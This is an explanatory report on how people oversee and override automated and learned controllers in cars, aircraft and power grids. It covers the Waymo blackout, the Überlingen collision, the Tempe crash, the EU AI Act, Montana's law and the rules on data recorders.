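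Remote help cannot deal with a danger two seconds away, because the helper first has to see the request and understand a situation they were not watching. It is for cars that have stopped or can safely wait. It is much cheaper than a driver in every car because one helper can serve many cars, but this works only while the cars need help at different times.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees the service, Waymo reported that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

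Waymo had designed its cars to treat junctions with dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them successfully that Saturday, according to a company statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote helper to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

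A simple model shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose 20 helpers serve 800 cars and each request takes one minute to answer, so that the helpers can deal with at most 20 requests a minute. A car stops when it makes a request and drives on when it has an answer. Ignoring random fluctuations, the number of stopped cars eventually settles at the values in the table. (All the inputs are invented; Waymo's actual staffing may be quite different.)

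| Driving time between requests | Helpers | Cars stopped at any moment | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 20 | 13 | 1 minute |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 40 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 80 | 73 | 1 minute |

In normal operation the helpers have time to spare. If requests for help double, a quarter of the fleet stands still, and if they rise to six times the normal rate, three quarters does. At that rate, doubling the number of helpers still leaves half the cars stranded. To keep the fleet moving, the company would need about four times its normal staff within minutes, for an event that may occur once in several years.

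This is another form of common-cause failure. A fault in one car occupies one helper for a minute, but a citywide power cut affects every car at once. Staffing based on the average number of requests does not account for this, however many years of data it uses, unless the data include such an event. The model also makes the optimistic assumption that a car can drive away once a helper answers its request. A post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so helpers might have to free cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

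Waymo said at a public hearing that the same surge had also delayed answers on the telephone line for police and firefighters, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. City officials and the company agreed that emergency crews do too much of the work of removing disabled cars. The city's transport agency, the SFMTA, cited three events in comments to the state commission in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, but did not say how many cars had stalled.

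Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The company could indeed have directed the cars to leave the streets sooner. During the outage it did instruct the fleet to pull over and park, and it later announced an update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. But the cars' software determined when they requested help and where they waited for it, so a better handover rule could have reduced the damage even with the same number of helpers.

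A handover rule would specify what the car does when the control centre doesn't answer within, say, 30 seconds. The car could treat the junction as a four-way stop, which it can do without help in most cases. This keeps traffic moving but skips the extra check when the car was unsure. It could also turn away from the junction and park, which is safer if there is somewhere to park. Either way, the car should send its request before it reaches a place where waiting blocks others. The control centre could also answer one question for many cars at once by confirming that the lights are out across a whole district.

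The UN rules may eventually cover how an automated car must perform when the remote support it expects does not arrive. In its paper on remote support, the United Kingdom suggests considering new requirements for this case. The group that will work on such amendments holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 December 2026 and must deliver its drafts by January 2029.

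## Override: whose command prevails

In an *override*, a person or system with priority cancels or replaces the active controller's command. Unlike a handover, an override needs no agreement. For example, an automatic brake overrides a driver who keeps accelerating, and the driver may be able to override the brake by pressing the accelerator harder.

### Four kinds of override

Engineers and lawmakers use the word for at least four actions, which need different controls and fail in different ways.

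| Action | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the machine | A worker presses the red button beside a robot | There may be no safe state to stop in |
| Vetoing one action | A fighter pilot interrupts an automatic pull-up | The controller may repeat the action |
| Taking manual control | A driver steers and brakes in place of the car | The person may not be ready |
| Disabling the controller for good | A grid operator disconnects a faulty controller | Its protection is missing in the next emergency |

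A good override takes authority away from one controller and leaves everything else working. The crews of the 737 MAX had no such override for MCAS. Their trim switches only interrupted it, and it came back five seconds later. The cut-out switches disabled it, but also disabled the pilots' own electric trim.

UN Regulation No. 152, on emergency braking in cars, has separate rules for interrupting the braking and for switching the system off. The driver can interrupt a single braking event with one deliberate action, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor. If the manufacturer also lets the driver switch the system off, doing so must take at least two deliberate actions, and the system comes back on the next time the car is started.

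### What has to happen before the harm

For an override to work, a person has to notice the error, decide to intervene, act, and see the machine respond, all before the harm occurs:

t_notice + t_decide + t_act + t_effect < t_harm

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second when its automatic brake mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and slows it at 8 metres per second squared. Another car is following 20 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking equally hard. If nobody overrides the system, the second car hits the first at a relative speed of about 43 km/h. If the first driver releases the brakes after 1.5 seconds, the cars miss each other by 2 metres. If the release takes 2 seconds, they collide at a relative speed of 29 km/h.

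So the driver's right to override prevents this crash only if the driver reacts quickly. A limit on how long or how hard the system may brake would also help a driver who reacts slowly.

After an override, something else must also be able to control the machine. An F-16 is aerodynamically unstable and needs its flight computer to stay in the air, so switching the computer off would not help the pilot. Switching off a learned controller would not help either if the controller had replaced both the conventional controls and the people who knew how to use them.

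### The case for a human override at all times

Designers can't foresee every situation, and a person may understand at a glance one that is new to the software. Anybody standing beside the Cruise taxi in San Francisco could have seen that it must not move. But it dragged the pedestrian for perhaps three or four seconds, so even a bystander with a stop button might have been too slow.

A person also adds a layer of protection that doesn't share the machine's sensors or training data. This matters most when nobody has verified the controller, because a person may catch some of the failures that testing missed.

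The argument from responsibility is that anyone the law or an employer holds accountable for an accident should have had the power to prevent it. This is persuasive, but responsibility can also be a reason against an override. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little real control. An override that nobody could use in time makes this worse, because the manufacturer can cite it after the accident as evidence that the person had control. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

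### How well people override

People often fail to override a machine that is wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students watch gauges in a simulated flight. Students with a usually reliable computer aid responded to only 59% of the events that it failed to mention, while students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65% of the time, although the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right.

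Drivers in a real car did not do much better than these students at a desk. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had people supervise a highly reliable self-driving system on a test track. After about half an hour, the car headed for a stationary car or a large bag without reacting to it. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. Reminders had kept them looking at the road with their hands on the wheel, and explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent the crashes. The drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but evidently expected the car to deal with it. An eye-tracking camera can't measure whether a driver will decide to intervene, which is where these drivers failed.

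A learned controller makes it harder for a driver to decide when to override. If a written rule is supposed to brake at 30 metres, a trained driver can tell at 25 metres that it has failed. A driver who doesn't know when a network should brake can't tell whether it has failed, and may keep waiting.

People also resist machines that are acting correctly. In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop slowed too much on its approach to Buffalo, New York. A conventional device called a stick pusher moved the control column forward three times to bring the aircraft out of a stall. The captain pulled back against it each time, and the aircraft crashed, killing 50 people.

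False alarms encourage this resistance. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found that about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If three out of four alarms are true, a person who responds at that rate but can't tell true alarms from false ones will, on average, ignore a quarter of the real emergencies.

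Some overrides are deliberate misuse. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 intentionally flew an Airbus A320 into a mountain, killing 150 people. A ground-collision system that pilots could not cancel might have prevented this, but if a sensor failed, such a system could also cause a crash the pilots could not stop. Preventing the rare malicious override justifies that risk only if engineers can show that false interventions are even rarer, which they currently can't do for a large learned controller.

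### One pedal, two emergencies

The same driver action can be right in one emergency and wrong in another. A driver who floors the accelerator is right if the system is braking for a shadow. In the original example, however, a real obstacle appears 40 metres ahead, and the system, left alone, stops the car 11 metres short of it. Suppose a startled driver means to brake but presses the accelerator instead. If the system gives way after one second and the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the car hits the obstacle at about 60 km/h, which is faster than the 56 km/h crash that occurred with no system.

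If the system cannot tell these drivers apart, its designer has to choose one rule for both. Suppose drivers resist 80% of false brakings and 5% of true ones. Suppose also that yielding to the driver in a true emergency always causes a crash, while continuing a false braking against the driver's will causes a crash in one case in 20. The table shows the results for 1,000 interventions (all the figures are invented).

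| | 10% of brakings are false | 60% of brakings are false |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who rightly resist | 80 | 480 |
| Drivers who wrongly resist | 45 | 20 |
| Crashes if the system gives way | 45 | 20 |
| Crashes if the system continues | 4 | 24 |

With the better system, letting the driver prevail causes about eleven times as many crashes as letting the controller prevail, but with the worse system it causes slightly fewer. The two rules are equally good when about 56% of interventions are false.

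Because genuine emergencies are rare, even occasional false braking can account for most of a system's interventions. If a car has one emergency every five years and the system brakes in each, a single false braking every four years makes 56% of its interventions false. The case for the driver's override therefore depends on the rate of false interventions in service. A manufacturer could start with a learned system that the driver can easily override, and make it harder to override once its record justifies this.

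A better signal of the driver's intent would reduce the conflict. Regulation No. 152 accepts flooring the accelerator as a sign that the driver is aware of the emergency, but a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake may do the same. Regulators recognize this problem, since a newer UN rule, Regulation No. 175, covers systems that limit acceleration when a driver seems to have pressed the wrong pedal. Steering away from the obstacle or using the indicator is stronger evidence that the driver has a plan.

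### When the off switch cuts the power

Override works differently on a power grid, where there may be minutes to decide but no safe way to stop. Suppose a storm takes out one line and leaves another at 120% of its limit, a load it can carry for 15 minutes before it disconnects. A learned controller proposes to cut power to part of a town to relieve the line, but the operator thinks this is a mistake.

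If the operator disables the controller after two minutes, 13 minutes remain to relieve the line by hand. An operator who needs 20 minutes will lose the line, and its load will shift to other lines, which may also fail. The override would then cause a larger power cut than the one it was meant to prevent.

A veto is safer here. The operator blocks only the order to cut off the town, and the controller may still propose other measures, such as changing the output of power stations. The operator's command prevails while there is time for another solution. If the line is still overloaded after, say, 12 minutes, a conventional program cuts off the smallest load that will end the overload.

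The operator also needs to know the true state of the grid. In August 2003 a cascading failure cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments' joint task force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented it. The local operators had the authority to do so, but their alarm software had failed and they did not realise how serious the situation was.

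### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a conventional collision-avoidance system that first warns the crew of nearby traffic and then, if necessary, issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. The units in the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

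BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, reconstructs the last minute:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down; TCAS tells it to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's co-pilot points out that TCAS says "climb"; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
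| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The Zurich controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines were off for maintenance. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

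The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. If both crews had followed the same source, they would probably have avoided the collision. If the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected, it would have passed above the Tupolev, which had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of impact. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended.

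According to the BFU, the Tupolev crew's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew also heard the same instruction twice from a controller who seemed to understand the whole situation. But the controller did not know what TCAS had told either crew, and wrongly told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was to their right.

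In October 2002 the investigators recommended that pilots follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the standards, changed its procedures accordingly in November 2003. Pilots must now follow the advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre opposite to the advisory. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, from the pilots' website Code7700, notes that American crews were already following this order of priority.

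The rule gives priority to the party with better information about the immediate danger. TCAS measures the other aircraft's position about once a second and coordinates its advisories to the two crews, while the air traffic controller had older radar data and did not know about either advisory. The rule applies only while the danger lasts, so the air traffic controller remains in charge of the rest of the flight.

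People do not always obey a priority rule. James Kuchar and Ann Drumm reported in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007) that only 13% of pilots around Boston responded to advisories as promptly and strongly as TCAS assumes, and almost a quarter manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Some of them had probably seen the other aircraft and judged the advisory unnecessary. A later version of the software handles such pilots better by reversing the other aircraft's advisory sooner.

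A learned collision-avoidance system would merit the same priority only with comparable evidence. It would also have to guarantee that two aircraft never receive the same advisory, even if their networks come from different training runs. Conventional code can enforce this by having one aircraft announce its direction and blocking the other from using that direction.

### The AI Act's article on human oversight

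European law takes a more general approach than ICAO. The AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. The current text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the overseers must be able to do "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
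- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article explicitly covers stopping and vetoing, and it mentions the weakness that Skitka and colleagues measured. But it sets no time limit, does not require evidence that overseers succeed in practice, and does not specify who controls the process after the stop. A grid controller may have no "safe state", but the words "appropriate and proportionate" presumably allow a manufacturer to provide a transfer to conventional control instead.

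The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

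The second date matters less here because, under the amended *Article 2*, Article 14 does not directly bind makers of cars and aircraft, just as it does not bind makers of machinery. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a compliance briefing, the Commission must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules for those sectors. Of the three situations above, only the grid controller will fall directly under Article 14.

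It is not always clear which AI systems count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft guidance, includes AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but excludes AI that warns operators of an impending outage or flags anomalies for them to check. A learned controller that itself acts to prevent a collapse should more clearly count as high-risk, because its failure could endanger people.

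The European Union also allows a long transition. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, and manufacturers may keep selling units of the same type. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Retraining a network could end the exemption earlier if it counts as a significant change.

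### Montana's abandoned off switch

Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), an amended version that still shows the deleted text, includes the much more specific duties first proposed for anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure. They would have had to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". Before a full shutdown, they would have had to consider the disruption it might cause. They would also have had to test, and review every year, a plan for running the facility without the AI.

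Those requirements made sense for a grid because they paired the off switch with a way to keep the power on, but the legislature deleted them all. The enacted version, Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), requires only a reasonable risk-management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. Under the provision, now in the state code as Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the operator develops this policy "after deploying the system".

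The NIST framework recommends ways to disengage or deactivate an AI system that misbehaves, so a conscientious operator may still have an off switch. But the law only requires operators to consider the framework in their policy, and a policy written after deployment comes too late to influence the design. It is also unclear which controllers the law covers, because it applies only to those that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in one, and it does not define "consequential decision."

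The change makes more sense given the main purpose of the Right to Compute Act, which is to restrict the state's power to limit the private use of computers. The act's supporters could argue that a general duty to revert to human control would have been wrong for facilities where people are slower or less reliable than the machine. That is a fair objection to the words "human control", but allowing reversion to conventional automation as well would have met it.

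### Government guidance on industrial AI

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* allows for that. It is voluntary joint guidance, published on 3 December 2025 by the cyber-security agencies of the United States, Australia and five other countries, together with the FBI. *Operational technology* means the computers that run physical processes, such as those in power stations and water works.

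The agencies' guidance advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to keep a way to return every AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. Operators should set the performance and safety thresholds below which this happens. They should also add the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to their existing safety procedures. Contracts with suppliers should state when operators can switch AI features off. The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

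CISA and its partners also recognise that having a person in the loop can fail. Problems can escalate before operators notice them, and operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand. The agencies recommend that staff practise checking the AI against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses. Such practice addresses noticing and deciding, the steps at which the students and the test-track drivers failed.

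The four texts differ most in what they provide for after the override:

| Text | Legal force | Override | Who or what takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding on grid safety components from December 2027 | Disregard, reverse or stop, as appropriate | Not specified, beyond a halt in a safe state |
| Montana bill as introduced | Never became law | Disable the AI's control | People, with a tested plan |
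| Montana law as enacted | Binding | Not required | Not specified |
| Joint agency guidance | Voluntary | Bypass, replace or switch off | Traditional automation or people |

None of them specifies how fast the override must work, and a single time limit would hardly suit both a reservoir and a circuit breaker. A regulator could instead require each operator to state how much time the process allows and to show in drills that staff can notice an error, decide and act within that time. If staff can't, the override has to be automatic.

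## What must be recorded, and what the records can show

An operator can prove that people and controllers acted in time only if there is a record of when each step happened. In a car without a driver, there may be little other evidence. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice for recorders, points out that the driving system could be the only source of evidence about a collision.

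To reconstruct an intervention, an investigator needs:

- the time of every entry, from synchronised clocks;
- the raw sensor data;
- the state that the software estimated from them, such as the gap and the speed;
- the command that each controller proposed, including controllers without authority;
- the value the monitor was checking, and its threshold;
- who or what held authority;
- the command that reached the actuators;
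- the machine's physical response;
- what any person did with the controls;
- the versions of the network and the other software.

### A sample log

Take the car from the switching-rule example, which approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. Its monitor switches to the fallback when the gap falls below about 41.5 metres, and the brakes take effect 0.3 seconds later. Part of its log might look like this:

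| Time (s) | Estimated gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Threshold (m) | Learned controller requests | Authority | Command sent | Measured deceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 43.4 | 20 | 41.5 | 20 m/s | Learned | Hold 20 m/s | 0 |
| 0.1 | 41.4 | 20 | 41.5 | 20 m/s | Learned | Hold 20 m/s | 0 |
| 0.2 | 39.4 | 20 | 41.5 | 20 m/s | Fallback | Full braking | 0 |
| 0.4 | 35.4 | 20 | 41.5 | 20 m/s | Fallback | Full braking | 8 |
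| 1.4 | 19.4 | 12 | 16.9 | 20 m/s | Fallback | Full braking | 8 |
| 2.9 | 10.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 20 m/s | Fallback | Full braking | 0 |

In this case, the learned controller gave a bad command and the other layers corrected it. If a tape measure confirms that the car stopped 10.4 metres short of the obstacle, the gap estimate was right. But the learned controller was still requesting 20 metres per second when the obstacle was 19.4 metres ahead. The investigator knows this only because the car kept logging the learned controller's requests after that controller had lost authority.

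Three other faults would each make the car hit the obstacle at about 45 km/h. The damage would look the same, but the logs would differ:

| Fault | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Sensor error (the gap reads 20 metres too long) | The switch and the braking are on time, but the estimated gap is still 20 metres at the impact |
| Late switch | The gap falls below the threshold at 0.1 seconds, but authority changes only at 1.2 seconds |
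| Fallback failure | The fallback orders full braking at 0.2 seconds, but the car slows by only 3.5 m/s² |

Other entries narrow down the cause. The raw data show whether the sensor was wrong or the software misread it. Low brake pressure suggests faulty brakes, while full pressure with sliding wheels suggests a slippery road. The log must also include the threshold, which may be wrong for the state of the road or the brakes.

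If two computers' clocks differ by half a second, a switch made on time can look late in the records. A low sampling rate also makes timing uncertain. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a September 2026 paper by BASt, Germany's road research institute, recording a car's turning rate at least ten times a second reduces the timing uncertainty from 500 to 100 milliseconds. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres in 500 milliseconds and 2 metres in 100. A recorder that samples twice a second could miss everything in the example log between crossing the threshold and braking.

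### Who was driving in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

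The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, and classified them at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. But Uber had programmed it to delay emergency action by one second, because the developers worried about false alarms. The system began to slow the car and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, switching the automation off.

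The full record showed that the automation had been driving until it was too late for anyone to do anything, whereas a recorder that stored only who had authority at impact would have shown the operator in control. Video from inside the car also showed that the operator had spent much of the approach looking down.

Late disengagements of this kind are not rare. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using the driver-assistance system Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency scenes. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the first impact. NHTSA's crash-reporting order deals with this by covering any crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

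### Reconstructing, checking and explaining

The Tempe records were good enough to reconstruct what happened. Records can also show whether a controller followed a rule. In the sample log, the gap fell below the threshold at 0.1 seconds and the brakes took effect 0.3 seconds later, as the design requires. This shows only that the car followed the rule according to its own estimate of the gap. With the sensor error, the log would still show full compliance until the crash.

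Explaining why a network chose an action is much harder. The sample log shows that the learned controller requested 20 metres per second, but not why. The network may have misidentified the obstacle as a shadow, or it may have identified the obstacle correctly and responded badly.

Recording a system's intermediate results helps investigators explain its errors. In Tempe, the log contained the software's changing labels for the pedestrian, and the investigators also learned how the software used them. Each time the label changed, the system discarded the pedestrian's previous positions, so it could not predict that the pedestrian was walking into the car's path. Investigators could also trace the error in the Cruise collision because the software had labelled the impact as a side collision. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking produces no such labels,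 so a manufacturer could satisfy every item on the list above and still be unable to explain the network's choice.

### What exact replay requires

Investigators can run the recorded inputs through the same network again. If its commands match the log, they can change one thing at a time, for instance by removing a shadow from the image, and see whether the network now commands braking. This shows which features of the image affected the decision, but not how the network combined them.

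An exact replay needs more than the network's weights and the camera images:

- every input in its original order and timing, including late and missing ones;
- the calibration of the sensors and all the code that prepares their data;
- whatever the software remembered from earlier, such as the tracks of moving objects;
- the starting value of any random-number generator;
- the same hardware, or hardware that rounds in the same way.

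The last item matters because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Graphics processors may change the order from run to run, and when a score is very close to the braking threshold, the difference in rounding can determine whether the car brakes. Developers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows the computation.

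A version number is useful only if it changes whenever the software does and somebody has kept the old version. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require a new software identification when a change alters a unit's function in a way that matters to the regulation. If a controller keeps learning in service, the record would need to include a copy of its weights from the time of the emergency.

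Replay also cannot show what would have happened if the network had acted differently, because every later input would have changed. Estimating that requires a simulation. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled while the automated system was driving. The braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. This result is useful evidence, but it depends on assumptions about how the pedestrian would have moved.

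### The emergencies nobody records

A recorder that starts only when the emergency controller acts will make that controller look better than it is. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 real emergencies. The controller acts in 900 of them and fails in 9. In another 40, it proposes to act but a plausibility check refuses. It fails to notice the remaining 60, of which 30 end in a collision and 30 end well because the driver reacts. The apparent failure rate depends on what the fleet records:

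| What the fleet records | Emergencies | Failures | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations only | 900 | 9 | 1.0% |
| Also refused activations | 940 | 49 | 5.2% |
| Also collisions without an activation | 970 | 79 | 8.1% |
| Also near misses that the driver resolved | 1,000 | 109 | 10.9% |

The true rate is eleven times the rate estimated from activations, and a larger fleet would not correct the error. The calculation of how many failure-free demands a manufacturer needs is valid only if the manufacturer would have noticed a failure.

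Refused activations are easy to record, although somebody has to work out which refusals were mistakes. Near misses are harder to record because the controller did not detect them. The recorder needs an independent trigger, such as hard braking or a sudden swerve, and analysts can also review random samples of ordinary driving. A trigger that is too sensitive fills the memory with harmless events. The industry associations OICA and CLEPA raised this objection in a May 2026 paper on heavy vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. They called sudden deceleration an unreliable sign of a crash and too sensitive a trigger for keeping detailed data over several months. That is a fair point about crashes, but a trigger that responds only to crashes would miss the events in the last row of the table.

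### What the law requires

The UN rules on automated driving, which are not yet in force, have the most detailed requirements. They require a *data storage system for automated driving* (DSSAD) that keeps two kinds of record. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, one is a log of time-stamped events, such as switching the automation on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, and fallback responses. The other is a detailed record of the car's motion and sensor information around a triggering event such as a collision. An amendment that GlobalAutoRegs also summarises requires images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it.

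Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, advised the British government on what this recorder should store. They explain that ordinary crash recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, so they may miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. The new recorder should capture such collisions, and should also record whether the system prompted the driver to take over and whether it prevented a takeover it classified as unsafe.

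Fourteen seconds is enough for the sample log but may be too short for a handover. If a car asks its driver to take over, waits ten seconds and then crashes, the recorder will have the time of the request but no image of the road at that moment. According to the notes of a March 2026 meeting of the responsible working group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the concept of a near miss and its contribution to safety also still needed clarification.

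These rules do not cover a learned emergency brake in a car that a person drives. The relevant device there is the ordinary crash recorder, whose requirements the group is also revising. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that in February the group had not agreed how long a period to record around automatic emergency braking.

Article 12 of the AI Act is broader and much less specific. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may pose a risk, and support monitoring after sale and during use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. The maker of a learned grid controller must therefore decide what level of traceability is appropriate, and could argue that a list of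 activations is enough. Other articles of the Act require providers and users to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Machinery Regulation sets a retention period of one year for data on safety-related decisions and five years for the log of software interventions and uploaded versions.

### Privacy, storage and who holds the evidence

Detailed records can also reveal where people went, when, and with whom. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), which covers ordinary crash recorders, excludes location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) would also exclude information about any user.

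This protects drivers but makes some investigations harder, because without the time of day an investigator cannot easily match a car's record with a traffic light's or a control centre's. The rules on automated driving instead allow timestamps but restrict access to them. Under the draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a car's display would show when the automation was switched on and off, subject to data-protection limits on who may see the times. Restricting access seems better for a controller with authority over people, especially if the car overwrites any data that a trigger hasn't marked for keeping.

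Numerical data needs little storage. Twenty values of four bytes each, recorded ten times a second for 14 seconds, take up about 11 kilobytes. Images need far more. One high-definition camera recording uncompressed video at 30 frames a second produces 2.6 gigabytes in the same 14 seconds, and eight cameras produce 21 gigabytes. Compression reduces this greatly but alters the pixels, so an exact replay may no longer be possible. A designer could keep compressed images for human investigators and, for replay, the smaller version of each image that the network received.

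In the March 2026 discussion of crash recorders, industry representatives opposed sampling ten times a second because it would be burdensome to implement. The group adopted the higher rate anyway because regulators wanted it for reconstructing accidents.

The most serious objection is that the manufacturer often controls evidence about its own liability. Chen and Hynd note that in Great Britain, a record showing that the automation was in control would make the company behind it liable instead of the person in the car. According to the *Washington Post*'s account of the 2025 trial over a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, the Tesla uploaded its crash data to the company within minutes and deleted its own copy. The plaintiffs obtained the data only after an expert they hired recovered traces of it from the car's computer. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data. The jury found the company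 partly responsible for the crash.

Manufacturers reply that raw data contain trade secrets and are easy to misread. The UN drafters' guidance partly addresses both sides' concerns by requiring that authorised parties can retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard. A manufacturer could also send a short digital fingerprint of each record to an independent body straight away. This would make later changes detectable, but it would not reveal an event that the car never recorded.

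Investigators also need the network itself for a replay, and a standard interface does not give them that. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles already let manufacturers keep confidential safety analyses on their own premises, as long as the approval authority can inspect them there. The same arrangement could be used after an accident, with the manufacturer running the replay on the archived version of the network while investigators supervise.
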